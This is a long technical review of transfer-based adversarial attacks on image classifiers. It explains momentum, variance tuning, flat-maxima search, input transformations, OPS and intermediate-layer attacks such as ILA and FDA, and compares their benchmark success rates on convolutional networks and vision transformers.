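Researchers usually explain this drop by analogy with overfitting. A model trained too long on too few examples begins to fit chance details of those examples and becomes less accurate on new data. In a transfer attack, the attacker adjusts pixels instead of weights, and the surrogate plays the role of the training data. Once the attacker has made the surrogate's loss high, each further step may exploit a quirk that no other network shares.

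*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao et al., 2017) gave an early version of this explanation. FGSM underfits the surrogate because a single gradient poorly predicts how the loss changes over a large step. Iterative FGSM overfits because it climbs greedily to a nearby local maximum of the loss. Different networks have similar but not identical boundaries between classes around a given image, and some of these maxima may lie in small high-loss regions that exist in only one network.

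Dong's group tested the idea by attacking Inception v3 with one to ten steps. With more steps, iterative FGSM gradually became less successful on three other networks. At ten steps, it fooled Inception v3 every time but Inception v4 on only 22.8% of images, while FGSM fooled Inception v4 on 28.2%. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Local Perturbation Augmentation* (2026) also treats the loss of transfer as a sign of overfitting.

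If the analogy holds, methods that reduce overfitting in training should also help attacks transfer between models. Two have worked especially well: optimisation methods that follow a steadier direction, and data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the data.

### Momentum

MI-FGSM, the attack that Dong's group proposed, keeps a running total of past gradients and steps in the direction of the total:

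gₖ₊₁ = μ · gₖ + ∇J(xₖ) / ‖∇J(xₖ)‖₁

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + α · sign(gₖ₊₁)

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all entries. The gradient's size varies a lot from step to step, so dividing by this sum gives every step equal weight and prevents the largest gradients from dominating the total. The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total is kept at each step. With μ = 0 the attack is ordinary iterative FGSM, and with μ = 1 it adds up all the normalised gradients. When Dong and colleagues varied μ from 0 to 2, the attack succeeded most often on other models when μ was about 1.

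Suppose the normalised gradient at one pixel value has a steady part of 0.2 and a part that alternates between +1 and −1, in arbitrary units. The attack moves the value by 1.6 brightness levels per step, and μ is 1.

| Step | Gradient | Running total | Change so far, iterative FGSM | Change so far, MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | +3.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | +1.6 | +4.8 |
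| 4 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | +6.4 |

Iterative FGSM follows the alternating part and moves the pixel value back and forth. MI-FGSM follows the running total, which stays positive because the alternating part contributes 1, 0, 1 and 0 over the first four steps while the steady part grows from 0.2 to 0.8. After ten steps, MI-FGSM has moved the value by the full 16 levels, while iterative FGSM has left it where it began. If the sequence started with −0.8, the total would be consistently positive only from the sixth step.

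*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes momentum as a way to prevent updates from oscillating strongly. Dong and colleagues found that, on real images, successive steps point in more similar directions with momentum (MI-FGSM) than without it (iterative FGSM). With Inception v3 as the surrogate, momentum also raised the transfer success rate from 22.8% to 48.8% on Inception v4 and from 16.2% to 35.6% on a 152-layer ResNet. In the 2026 benchmark, it raises the overall average from 27.7% to 38.3%.

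Momentum may also improve transfer by making the perturbation larger. In the numerical example, it moves the pixel value further from its original, and Dong and colleagues noted that steadier steps produce perturbations with a larger L2 norm, which may itself help transfer. Szegedy's group had already seen transfer rise when they increased only a perturbation's length. But size can't be the whole explanation, because MI-FGSM beats FGSM on all seven unseen models with standard training. FGSM already moves practically every pixel value by the full ε, so no attack within the same limit can have a noticeably larger L2 norm.

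A variant named after the mathematician Yurii Nesterov computes the gradient at the point where the accumulated momentum is about to take the image. It adds little, averaging 40.0% on the benchmark.

### Averaging over nearby images

Momentum uses only the gradients at points the attack has already visited. Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, added gradients from the surrounding region. They sample N noisy copies of the image and compute

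V(x) = (1/N) · Σᵢ ∇J(x + rᵢ) − ∇J(x)

where each entry of the noise rᵢ lies between −1.5ε and 1.5ε. Wang and He call V the gradient variance, although it is a difference between two gradients and not a variance in the statistical sense. At every step, the attack adds the V from the previous step to the current gradient, normalises the result and feeds it into the momentum.

If the gradient changes little from one step to the next, the two single-point gradients nearly cancel, leaving roughly the average gradient over the neighbours. A quirk of the surrogate that affects only a tiny region around the current image contributes little to that average.

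With 20 neighbours and Inception v3 as the surrogate, variance tuning raised MI-FGSM's success rate on Inception v4 from 43.6% to 71.7%, and on a 101-layer ResNet from 35.7% to 60.2%. It also increased the number of gradients computed per image from 10 to about 210. Its average in the 2026 benchmark is 52.7%.

Later attacks choose or weight the neighbours differently. One of the more successful is the gradient relevance attack, with an average of 67.9%. As Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, it weights the neighbours' gradients by their relevance to the current gradient. It also adjusts the step size when the sign of the update keeps flipping, since frequent flips suggest that the search is stuck.

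### Searching for flat maxima

Other attacks look for an image whose whole neighbourhood has a high loss. If another network's loss has the same shape as the surrogate's but is slightly shifted, an image on a narrow peak of the surrogate's loss may have a low loss on the other network, while an image on a broad plateau will probably still have a high one.

Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) turns this picture into a contest between two perturbations:

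maximise over δ the value of [ min over ‖n‖∞ ≤ εₙ of J(x + δ + n) ]

RAP's inner search finds the small extra change n that lowers the loss most. The outer step then changes δ to raise the loss with n added. RAP averages 53.6% in the benchmark, only slightly more than variance tuning.

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) introduced PGN, which penalises the length of the gradient because a short gradient means that the loss is nearly level. Reducing that length requires second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes as the pixels change. For an image with 150,528 values, the full table of second derivatives would have more than 22 billion entries. PGN avoids computing it by comparing gradients at nearby points, and reaches an average success rate of 70.6%.

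MEF, from *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024), is the best gradient-based attack in the benchmark, at 77.5%. Like RAP, it raises the loss where it is lowest, but it considers whole neighbourhoods instead of single points. It estimates the worst neighbourhood by sampling and saves computation by reusing gradients from the outer search in the inner one.

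Flatness is a plausible but unproven explanation for these results. Both papers acknowledge that they link flat maxima to transfer only by experiment and have no theory to explain the link.

### Computing gradients on transformed copies

Data augmentation makes a trained model less dependent on details of its training images, for example by showing it each photograph in several sizes. Input-transformation attacks do something similar to the perturbation. They solve

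maximise the average over T of J(f(T(x + δ)), y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where f is the surrogate, y is the correct label and T is a randomly chosen transformation. At each step the attacker transforms the current image, computes the loss on the result, and traces the gradient back through T to the original pixels. The surrogate combined with T behaves like a slightly different classifier, so one network can stand in for several. Most of these attacks use MI-FGSM to take the steps.

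The choice of T depends on what all the models are assumed to have in common. **Random resizing and padding**, the earliest of these methods, relies on models recognising an object at slightly different sizes and positions. At each step, with some probability, the attack resizes the image by a random amount and pads it to a fixed size. Gu and colleagues report that raising this probability improves transfer and only mildly weakens the attack on the surrogate. The method transforms a single copy per step, so it needs no more gradients than MI-FGSM, yet it raises the benchmark average from 38.3% to 49.6%. Averaging the gradient over several copies resized by different amounts raises it to 68.1%.

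**Translation** assumes that small shifts don't change what a model recognises. Models rely on different regions of an image, so the aim is a perturbation that still works when every pixel moves by a few places. When an image shifts, a convolutional network's response shifts with it and otherwise stays nearly the same, so the attacker can compute one gradient and blur it instead of computing a gradient for every shift. The method helps mainly against defences. On models with standard training it hardly helps and can lower the success rate, which on Swin falls from 28.1% with MI-FGSM to 19.0% with translation.

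**Scaling** divides the pixel values by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which makes the image progressively darker, and averages the five gradients. The size of the image doesn't change. The assumption is that a model's loss depends little on overall brightness. Scaling has an average success rate of 47.9%, slightly lower than random resizing, although it uses five times as many gradients.

**Admix** adds a faint copy of a photograph from another class and keeps the original label. It relies on models still recognising the main object through the overlay. Mixup, a related training technique, also blends the labels, but Gu and colleagues report that doing this in attacks made them much weaker on the surrogate and barely improved transfer. Admix averages 56.6%.

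**Frequency-domain noise** rewrites the image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse shading to fine texture. It then adds noise, randomly rescales the strength of each pattern and converts the result back into pixels. This makes sense if models that share a task differ in how much they rely on coarse and fine detail, because the perturbation then has to work for many mixtures of the two. The attack's average is 68.7%.

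**Block shuffling** cuts the image into blocks, then rearranges and rotates them. This is meant to make the regions that matter for classification more consistent across models, and it assumes that parts of an object remain informative when its layout is broken. The method averages 74.0%.

There is some direct evidence that models rely on different parts of an object. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) drew heatmaps of the regions that most influenced each network's answer. For a picture of a snake, ResNet-18 relied on the belly and Swin on the head and tail. They also found that resizing, scaling and Admix barely moved ResNet-18's heatmap, while block shuffling often moved it off the object. Their attack therefore leaves the blocks in place. It divides the image into four blocks, enlarges each by up to 30%, rotates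 two of them slightly, and averages the gradient over 20 copies transformed this way.

Liu and colleagues attribute poor transfer to these differences in attention, but this can explain only part of the results. Resizing and Admix barely change the heatmap but improve transfer considerably. They may work because a perturbation that depends on the exact value and position of every pixel stops working after these changes.

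Most of these methods apply the same kind of transformation throughout an attack. *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024) instead searches for the most helpful combination at each step. It averages 76.4%, second among the transformation attacks in the benchmark and almost level with MEF.

### OPS and the price of many gradients

The clear winner is OPS, at 91.2%. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*, built it by combining transformed copies with the sampling of nearby images. Each step runs as follows:

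1. Compute the gradient at the current image.
2. Add random noise to the image. The largest possible change to a pixel value ranges from half of ε to three times ε.
3. Apply a random transformation to the noisy image and compute the gradient again. The transformations include resizing with padding, scaling and common forms of data augmentation, used singly or in chains of up to four.
4. Repeat this for Nₑ noise samples with Nₚ transformations each, average all the gradients, and take a step of MI-FGSM.

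Guo's group justify the design with an argument about the distance between classifiers, which they define as the difference between their average losses on ordinary images. The surrogate and the target model both classify well, so both losses are small and the two models must be close together. An attack that works on many of the surrogate's neighbours should therefore have a good chance of working on the target model.

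The experiments support OPS much better than this theoretical argument does. Two networks with the same average loss have a distance of zero under its definition, even if they misclassify entirely different images and have unrelated gradients. A small distance therefore gives no reason to expect a perturbation to transfer from one network to another.

An attack with T steps needs T · (Nₑ · Nₚ + 1) gradients per image. Guo and colleagues varied the number of samples with ResNet-18 as the surrogate and ViT, a very different kind of network, as the target.

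| Noise samples × transformations | Gradients per image | Success on ViT |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 (default) | 260 | 58.7% |
| 10 × 10 | 1,010 | 71.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 2,260 | 74.6% |
| 20 × 20 | 4,010 | 75.3% |
| 30 × 30 | 9,010 | 76.3% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first thousand or so gradients, and the next 8,000 add only five percentage points. More computation accounts for only part of OPS's success. In the same test, variance tuning used about 210 gradients and reached 28.3%, less than half the success rate of default OPS. The strongest competitor, an attack that warps the image elastically, reached 56.1%, slightly below default OPS.

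Guo and colleagues found that when OPS uses very few samples, random resizing, alone or averaged over several copies, outperforms it at similar running times. They explain that most of the transformations in their set are less effective than resizing, and that an attack drawing only a few of them will often not include resizing.

Wang and colleagues leave the settings of each attack to their published code, so their paper doesn't give the number of gradients used to reach 91.2%. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) combines OPS with a different update rule, which uses the momentum itself instead of its sign. The rule multiplies the momentum by a separate factor for each pixel value, and these factors never increase during the attack.

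### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

The benchmark's surrogate is convolutional, so the table separates results for the three other convolutional networks from those for the four vision transformers. The group averages are simple means of the rates Wang and colleagues report, and the last column is their own average over all 13 models and defences.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Other convolutional networks | Vision transformers | Overall average |
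|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 45.2% | 16.0% | 30.3% |
| Iterative FGSM | 99.6% | 29.3% | 12.3% | 27.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 49.6% | 22.8% | 38.3% |
| Variance tuning | 99.6% | 65.0% | 46.7% | 52.7% |
| PGN | 98.7% | 86.8% | 67.3% | 70.6% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 93.6% | 81.6% | 77.5% |
| Resizing and padding | 98.7% | 64.8% | 40.5% | 49.6% |
| Admix | 100.0% | 75.1% | 50.6% | 56.6% |
| Frequency-domain noise | 98.0% | 86.1% | 67.8% | 68.7% |
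| Block shuffling | 99.0% | 94.4% | 77.1% | 74.0% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.7% | 94.8% | 91.2% |

Every attack succeeds less often on the transformers than on the convolutional networks. The difference is 27 percentage points for MI-FGSM and only four for OPS, but much of this narrowing occurs because success rates can't exceed 100%. OPS still fails about four times as often on the transformers (5.2% of images) as on the convolutional networks (1.3%), and the ratio for block shuffling is also about four. The strongest attacks rarely fail on either kind of network, but transformers are still harder to fool.

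Attack success also varies among transformers. Block shuffling fools Visformer, which combines convolutional layers with attention, on 89.3% of images, but the original ViT on only 54.3%. On ViT, MEF succeeds on 68.4% of images and OPS on 90.6%. An attack's average success rate over several transformers can therefore hide a much lower rate on the one that least resembles the surrogate.

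## Why attack an intermediate layer instead of the output?

Momentum, variance tuning and OPS all start from a loss at the surrogate's final output, so researchers call them loss-based attacks. A feature-level attack computes its objective from the activations of one or more intermediate layers. It still changes only the pixels, within the same limit ε. At each step, the attacker runs the current image through the surrogate up to a chosen layer l and scores the feature map there. The gradient of that score with respect to the pixels gives the direction of the step. The simplest version does not use the layers above l, and the target model still receives an ordinary image.

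The usual argument for attacking an intermediate layer is that the attack is more likely to transfer to other models. Early layers of a classifier respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers to more complex ones. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability*, hypothesized that networks trained on the same task have similar features up to some depth and then diverge. If so, an attack on the output may exploit final layers that are specific to the surrogate, and the attacker should instead disturb the deepest layer whose features other models share.

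Another reason is that the limit ε caps the size of a perturbation in the image but not the size of the shift it causes in a feature map. Two perturbations of equal size in pixels may shift the features by very different amounts. In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019) hoped to increase the shift in the features, since a larger perturbation in the image would be visible.

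Neither argument shows that a suitable shared layer exists. All ImageNet classifiers use the same 1,000 classes, so their outputs are also comparable, although each network computes them differently. Most of the evidence about middle layers is indirect and comes from testing whether attacks on them transfer.

### Copying the features of another image

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, were among the first to attack internal features. They took an original image x and an unrelated guide image x_g, and solved

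minimise ‖f_l(x′) − f_l(x_g)‖₂² subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ 10/255

where f_l(x) is the output of layer l. The objective contains no label. In a test on 100 pairs of images, they attacked the last layer before the logits of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. CaffeNet never gave the altered image its original label, and in 95% of cases it gave the label of the guide. The altered images still looked like the originals, with no visible trace of the guide.

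The altered image resembled the guide in its features as well as its label. Sabour and colleagues found that in 71% of cases, the three training images with features closest to the altered image's were the same three as for the guide. The attack was less effective at earlier layers, leaving 66% of the original distance to the guide at the second convolutional layer, compared with 12% at the last layer before the logits.

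Sabour and colleagues also attacked an untrained CaffeNet. With random orthonormal weights, the attack again left 12% of the distance at that late layer, and with ordinary random weights it left 26%. An attacker can evidently manipulate features in a network that has learned nothing, so being able to move a layer's features easily is not evidence that other models use the same ones. The results also did not fit the linear explanation of adversarial examples well. When they replaced the network with its linear approximation around the original image, the attack never removed more than about a fifth of the distance.

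On average, other networks misclassified 54% of the altered images, but they usually did not choose the guide's label. Sabour and colleagues did not aim for transfer or test whether a loss-based attack of the same size would have transferred less. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) used the same kind of distance with simple gradient steps. Its target could be any list of activations, whether or not a real image produced it.

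### Imitating a whole class

Nathan Inkawhich's group turned feature matching into a transfer attack in 2019. Their targeted Activation Attack moves the image's features at one layer towards those of a single picture of the desired class. The group later reported that the attack rarely succeeded on ImageNet and depended on a careful choice of that picture.

Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, replaced the single picture with a model of the whole class. For a chosen layer l and class t, they trained a small network to estimate the probability that a feature map comes from an image of class t. It has two hidden layers of 200 units each and learns from the ImageNet training set, while the surrogate's own weights stay fixed. The feature distribution attack then solves

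maximise p(t | f_l(x + δ)) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 16/255

One variant also lowers the probability of the original class. Another adds the distance between the new and original features, divided by the length of the original features. The table shows how often the target model gave the chosen label, which was picked at random for each image. The baseline is a targeted version of MI-FGSM. The arrows run from the surrogate model to the target model.

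| Attack | DenseNet-121 → VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 → VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted MI-FGSM | 1.4% | 2.2% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Feature distribution attack | 15.5% | 18.1% | 12.6% | 6.9% |
| With the original class lowered | 21.7% | 23.4% | 15.9% | 10.2% |
| With feature distance added | 29.0% | 30.9% | 24.3% | 15.9% |

Adding feature distance multiplies the success rate by nearly two or more in all four pairings, even though Inkawhich and colleagues gave this term a weight of only one millionth. So small a weight is probably enough because the small network soon assigns a probability close to 1 to the features belonging to class t. Its gradient then nearly vanishes, as the gradient of cross-entropy does when a classifier is confident, so even a tiny second term can set the direction of the remaining steps.

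Preparing the attack for every ImageNet class at one layer of one surrogate takes 1,000 small networks, but an attacker interested in a few labels needs only a few.

### Moving features away from the original

An untargeted attack doesn't need a guide image, because any large enough change to the features may cause a misclassification. Transferable Adversarial Perturbations (TAP), which Zhou and colleagues published in 2018, adds two terms to the ordinary classification loss. The first rewards large differences between the feature maps of the original and altered images at all layers. The second rewards smooth perturbations by blurring the perturbation and measuring what is left, so changes that cancel out between neighbouring pixels contribute nothing.

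The Neural Representation Distortion Method (NRDM), from Naseer and colleagues in the same year, drops the classification loss and uses one layer:

maximise ‖f_l(x′) − f_l(x)‖₂ subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The attacker needs neither a label nor the layers above l. But the feature distance is zero at the original image and grows in every direction from there, so the gradient at that point gives no direction for the first step. The attack therefore has to start from a slightly noisy copy.

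Dispersion Reduction, by Lu and colleagues, minimises the standard deviation of the activations in the layer's feature map, without comparing the image with the original. This reduces the contrast that later layers rely on. The Feature Disruptive Attack (FDA) of 2019 also works without a label, but it pushes strong and weak activations in opposite directions.

All of these objectives reward feature change whether or not it makes misclassification more likely. Random noise also changes features but hardly affects the label, so an attack that only maximises distance may use much of its pixel budget on harmless change.

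### The Intermediate Level Attack

The Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) takes the direction from an adversarial example that already exists. The main version, from 2019, runs as follows:

1. Attack the surrogate with a baseline method, for example ten steps of iterative FGSM. Call the result x′.
2. Record how far the baseline moved the features at layer l: d = f_l(x′) − f_l(x).
3. Go back to the original image x and take ten new steps, using the sign of the gradient, that raise

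(f_l(x″) − f_l(x)) · d

4. After each step, clip the image x″ as in iterative FGSM.

The expression in step 3 is a dot product. Since d stays fixed, increasing the dot product is the same as lengthening the projection of the new shift onto d, the part of the shift that points in the baseline's direction.

Suppose layer l had only two activations and the baseline moved them by (2, 0). A perturbation that moves them by (−7, 0) covers a distance of 7, while one that moves them by (4, 3) covers a distance of 5. Maximizing distance alone would select (−7, 0), although it moves the activations in the opposite direction from the baseline. The projections onto the baseline's direction are −7 and 4, so ILA selects (4, 3). The sideways drift is acceptable because the shift in the useful direction doubles from 2 to 4. The dot product also has a nonzero gradient at the original image, so ILA needs no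 random start.

Huang and colleagues regard the baseline's direction as a hint. It can't be the best direction for transfer, but it transfers far better than random noise. A flexible version of ILA scores the direction and the length separately:

maximise α · ‖Δ″‖ / ‖d‖ + cos(Δ″, d)

Here Δ″ is the new shift, the cosine measures how closely its direction matches d, and α sets how much weight its length gets. In tests with ResNet-18 as the surrogate, tuning α for each target model lowered that model's accuracy by only about one more percentage point.

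The group tested the projection version on CIFAR-10 with ε of about four brightness levels. The next table shows DenseNet-121's accuracy on attack images made using ResNet-18, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. In each row, ILA replaced some of the baseline's steps.

| Baseline | Accuracy after baseline alone | Accuracy after baseline and ILA |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 45.8% | 27.7% |
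| MI-FGSM | 35.1% | 30.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 84.4% | 41.7% |
| DeepFool | 89.1% | 43.8% |

ILA helps DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack most, because they aim for small perturbations, which barely transfer, and ILA enlarges them. Its gain over MI-FGSM is under five points. Iterative FGSM is weaker than MI-FGSM on its own but was a better guide for ILA. On the surrogate itself, ILA made the attack less effective, raising ResNet-18's accuracy from 3.3% under iterative FGSM alone to 7.6%.

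Huang and colleagues compared ILA with two attacks designed for transfer, using ImageNet and Inception v3 as the surrogate. TAP left Inception v4 with 21.5% accuracy, which ILA lowered to 16.3%. Random resizing and padding left it with 50.2%, which ILA lowered to 26.7%. The group rebuilt TAP because its code was not public, so their TAP result may understate the original attack's strength.

### Using every step of the baseline

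ILA keeps only the baseline's final image. Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, used the intermediate images as well. At each step t of the baseline they recorded the shift in the features, h_t − h_0, and the loss J_t. They then fitted a vector w that predicts the loss from the shift:

minimise over w: Σ_t (w · (h_t − h_0) − J_t)² + λ‖w‖²

This is linear regression with a penalty λ that keeps the weights small. The attack then maximises (f_l(x″) − h_0) · w, with w replacing ILA's direction d. If the attacker records only one shift, w points along d and the two methods are the same.

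A feature map may have many thousands of activations while the baseline takes only ten steps, so the data hardly constrain the regression weights w. Small values of the penalty λ worked badly. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the average success rate peaked at 79.55% with λ = 10 and was 79.38% with λ infinite. With an infinite penalty, w points in the direction of the sum of the recorded shifts, each multiplied by its loss. This weighted sum therefore works almost as well as the best regression.

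Li and colleagues tested how long to run iterative FGSM before applying ILA. They attacked 3,000 CIFAR-100 images, using VGG-19 and a wide ResNet in turn as surrogate and target. ILA transferred best after about ten steps of iterative FGSM and steadily worse after longer runs. They concluded that early results overfit the surrogate less. Without ILA, more steps improved transfer in this test, so the best starting image for ILA need not be the one that transfers best by itself. Dong and colleagues had found the opposite effect on ImageNet, where more steps of iterative FGSM reduced transfer.

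Intermediate-Level Perturbation Decay (ILPD), a later attack, removes the separate baseline and moves the objective back to the output. At a middle layer, it mixes the features of the altered image with those of the original, which weakens the shift caused by the alteration. It then passes the mixture through the remaining layers and computes the ordinary loss at the output. Because the weakened shift still has to raise the loss, the attacker has to make the full shift larger and keep it in a direction that raises the loss.

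### Choosing the layer

In the 2018 tests, Huang and colleagues ran the flexible version of ILA at every major layer of ResNet-18. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy after each attack.

| Layer attacked | ResNet-18 (surrogate) | DenseNet-121 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 12.3% | 36.9% | 44.5% |
| First normalisation | 12.6% | 38.5% | 46.0% |
| Block 1 | 15.4% | 43.8% | 51.1% |
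| Block 2 | 12.7% | 35.0% | 43.8% |
| Block 3 | 7.4% | 27.4% | 36.1% |
| Block 4 | 5.5% | 43.2% | 57.0% |
| Logits | 6.0% | 44.9% | 58.0% |
| None (iterative FGSM alone) | 3.3% | 45.8% | 58.6% |

Attacking block 3 works best against both target models, and moving one block later loses nearly the whole gain. We would expect this drop if the last block's features were specific to ResNet-18. The results for the early layers fit that explanation less well. If features simply became less alike across models with depth, the first convolution's features should be the most widely shared, yet attacking them is much less effective than attacking block 3. Attacking block 1 is also less effective than attacking the layers on either side of it.

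An attacker can't run this sweep against an unknown model, so Huang and colleagues looked for a rule that uses only the surrogate. For each version of ILA, they measured how far it moved the features at every layer, relative to the baseline. This ratio usually peaks at the layer under attack. Their rule is to attack the latest layer that still shows such a peak, which is block 3 for ResNet-18. With GoogLeNet as the surrogate, the rule selects a late layer, though a much earlier one worked slightly better against most target models. For example, ResNet-18 as a target retained 34.0% accuracy after the attack on the late layer and 32.7% after the attack on the early one. Since two distant layers work about equally well, this result suggests that networks don't start to differ at a single depth.

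The group offered different explanations in its two papers. In 2018 it based its argument on features that models share, and added that later layers dampen an unstructured disturbance, so one introduced at a later layer is more likely to reach the output. The group also attacked the 256 channels of one ResNet-18 layer one at a time. Channels whose activations varied most across the dataset gave the most transferable perturbations. The group took this to mean that these channels carry information the models share, but highly variable channels may also be easier to change by a large amount.

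In a geometric argument from 2019, Huang and colleagues compared a perturbation that fools four networks at once with one from iterative FGSM. The deeper the layer, the smaller the angle between the shifts the two perturbations cause in the surrogate's features, so the iterative FGSM direction is a better guide in late layers. Some of this is bound to happen, because both perturbations fool the surrogate and so must change its last layers in a similar way. But the surrogate is also almost linear in its last layers, which is a drawback. ILA treats the boundary between classes as flat, and near the output that is accurate for the surrogate but probably not for other networks. To test this, the group inserted three extra layers near the end of ResNet-18. ILA lost less of its effect in late layers when the extra layers had nonlinear functions between them than when they were purely linear.

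Inkawhich and colleagues also found that middle layers worked best for targeted attacks on ImageNet. They numbered the tested layers from the input upwards. In DenseNet-121, with layers 0 to 12, attacking layer 7 gave the highest average targeted success rate on the other networks, 34%. The best layer in ResNet-50 was layer 8, at 18%, and the best in VGG-19 was layer 5, at only 2.3%. These figures come from a test with ten classes, but the layers chosen for DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 also worked in a test with all 1,000.

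For any one surrogate, the success rate rose and fell with depth in much the same way whichever network was the target. An attacker can therefore find a good layer by testing on any spare model. Inkawhich and colleagues proposed that the peak marks the point where features stop being specific to the task and become specific to the model. The similar curves are compatible with that explanation, but they show only that the best layer depends on the surrogate. VGG-19 also has a peak, even though attacks built on it almost never transfer to other models.

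### Results under common conditions

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes TAP, ILA, the regression attack and ILPD, but neither NRDM nor Dispersion Reduction. It also includes LTP (Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations), which trains a second network, called a generator, to produce a perturbation for each image. During training, the generator learns to maximise the distance between a given classifier's feature maps for the original and altered images. Once trained, it produces each perturbation in a single pass, without gradients.

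The first column of figures gives the mean success rate on VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3, computed from the benchmark's individual rates. The other columns give the success rates on Inception-v3 and ViT separately.

| Attack | Other convolutional networks | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 29.3% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 49.6% | 37.4% | 14.5% |
| TAP | 84.0% | 64.8% | 15.2% |
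| ILA | 55.6% | 33.4% | 12.8% |
| Li and colleagues' regression | 48.2% | 21.7% | 8.3% |
| ILPD | 81.8% | 72.2% | 44.6% |
| LTP | 99.0% | 98.8% | 53.5% |

ILA beats MI-FGSM by about 11 percentage points on VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2 but does worse on Inception-v3 and ViT. Wang and colleagues report an average of 37.7% for ILA, just below MI-FGSM's 38.3%, but the 13 rates in ILA's row average 39.4%. That modest overall gain agrees with Huang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, where ILA improved far less on MI-FGSM than on iterative FGSM. The regression attack does better than iterative FGSM on all seven unseen models with standard training but worse than ILA on each of them, whereas Li and colleagues found that it did better than ILA on CIFAR-100.

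TAP does far better than ILA on convolutional networks, although it rewards distance in feature space without specifying a direction. It also keeps the classification loss, which may supply the missing direction. Its advantage disappears on ViT, where it only matches MI-FGSM. Convolutional networks may share features that a transformer lacks, but that can't be the only obstacle, because ILPD succeeds about three times as often as TAP on ViT with the same convolutional surrogate.

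LTP has the highest average of any generator in the benchmark, at 75.1%. A generator trained with a loss on the classifier's output averages 69.6%, and fools ViT on only 38.3% of images. This suggests that feature distance is the better training loss, though the two generators may also differ in their training images. Part of LTP's strength probably comes from training a generator, which has to learn perturbations that work across a whole training set and so can rely less on the details of any one picture.

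These results don't show that attacking an intermediate layer is better in general. Among the attacks in the table, only LTP comes close to the best loss-based methods, and unlike them it requires a training run. MEF averages 77.5% and OPS 91.2%, both with an objective computed at the output.

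## How does the Feature Disruptive Attack corrupt internal features?

When an attack makes a network label a dog as a teapot, the activations in the deeper layers may still describe a dog almost up to the final scores. Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, concluded that loss-based attacks leave much of this original content in place, and they designed the Feature Disruptive Attack (FDA) to remove it. Whether the content remains matters to any program that uses a network's activations instead of its label, such as one that writes captions for photographs.

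### Rebuilding an image from its activations

Ganeshan's group began with feature inversion, which reconstructs an image from the activations of one layer. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, record the activations Φ₀ that an image produces, start again from random noise, and change the pixels step by step to solve

minimise ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖₂² + λR(x)

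The first term pulls the activations of the new image x towards the recorded ones. The second penalises images that look unnatural, such as those whose neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Inversion needs this penalty because a deep layer discards detail, so many images, including some that look like noise, produce nearly the same activations.

Ganeshan and colleagues inverted a late layer of Inception-v3 to reconstruct images from its features. The reconstruction from an image attacked with projected gradient descent (PGD) closely resembled the one from the clean image, while the reconstruction from an FDA image showed nothing recognisable. When they inverted successive layers of VGG-16, the original content faded from the FDA image's reconstructions only in the later layers.

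The penalty makes the PGD result harder to interpret. Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that adversarial noise is a fine pattern that rarely occurs in natural images, so their method tends to exclude it. Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu strengthened this tendency by boosting the coarse patterns in the gradient (*Supplementary for FDA*, 2019). A reconstruction may therefore resemble the clean image partly because the method can't reproduce what the attack added. But the penalty alone can't produce a dog, since the FDA reconstructions didn't contain one.

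Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, object that whole-image inversion mixes the effects of all the layers with those of the penalty, and that researchers usually judge the results by eye on a few networks. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, confirmed that two photographs that look nothing alike can have nearly the same activations in the late layers of a network with standard training, as Sabour's feature-matching attack had suggested. The reconstructions are best read as illustrations, and the measurements below are stronger evidence.

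### The objective

FDA tries to weaken the activations that support the current prediction and strengthen those that don't. It works as follows:

1. Run the clean image through the network and record the feature map after every nonlinear function.
2. At each position in a feature map, compute the mean activation across the channels. Channels above the mean form the upper group, which FDA treats as support for the prediction, and channels below it form the lower group. These groups stay fixed for the rest of the attack.
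3. Run the altered image through the network and give each layer the score

L = log ‖lower group‖₂ − log ‖upper group‖₂

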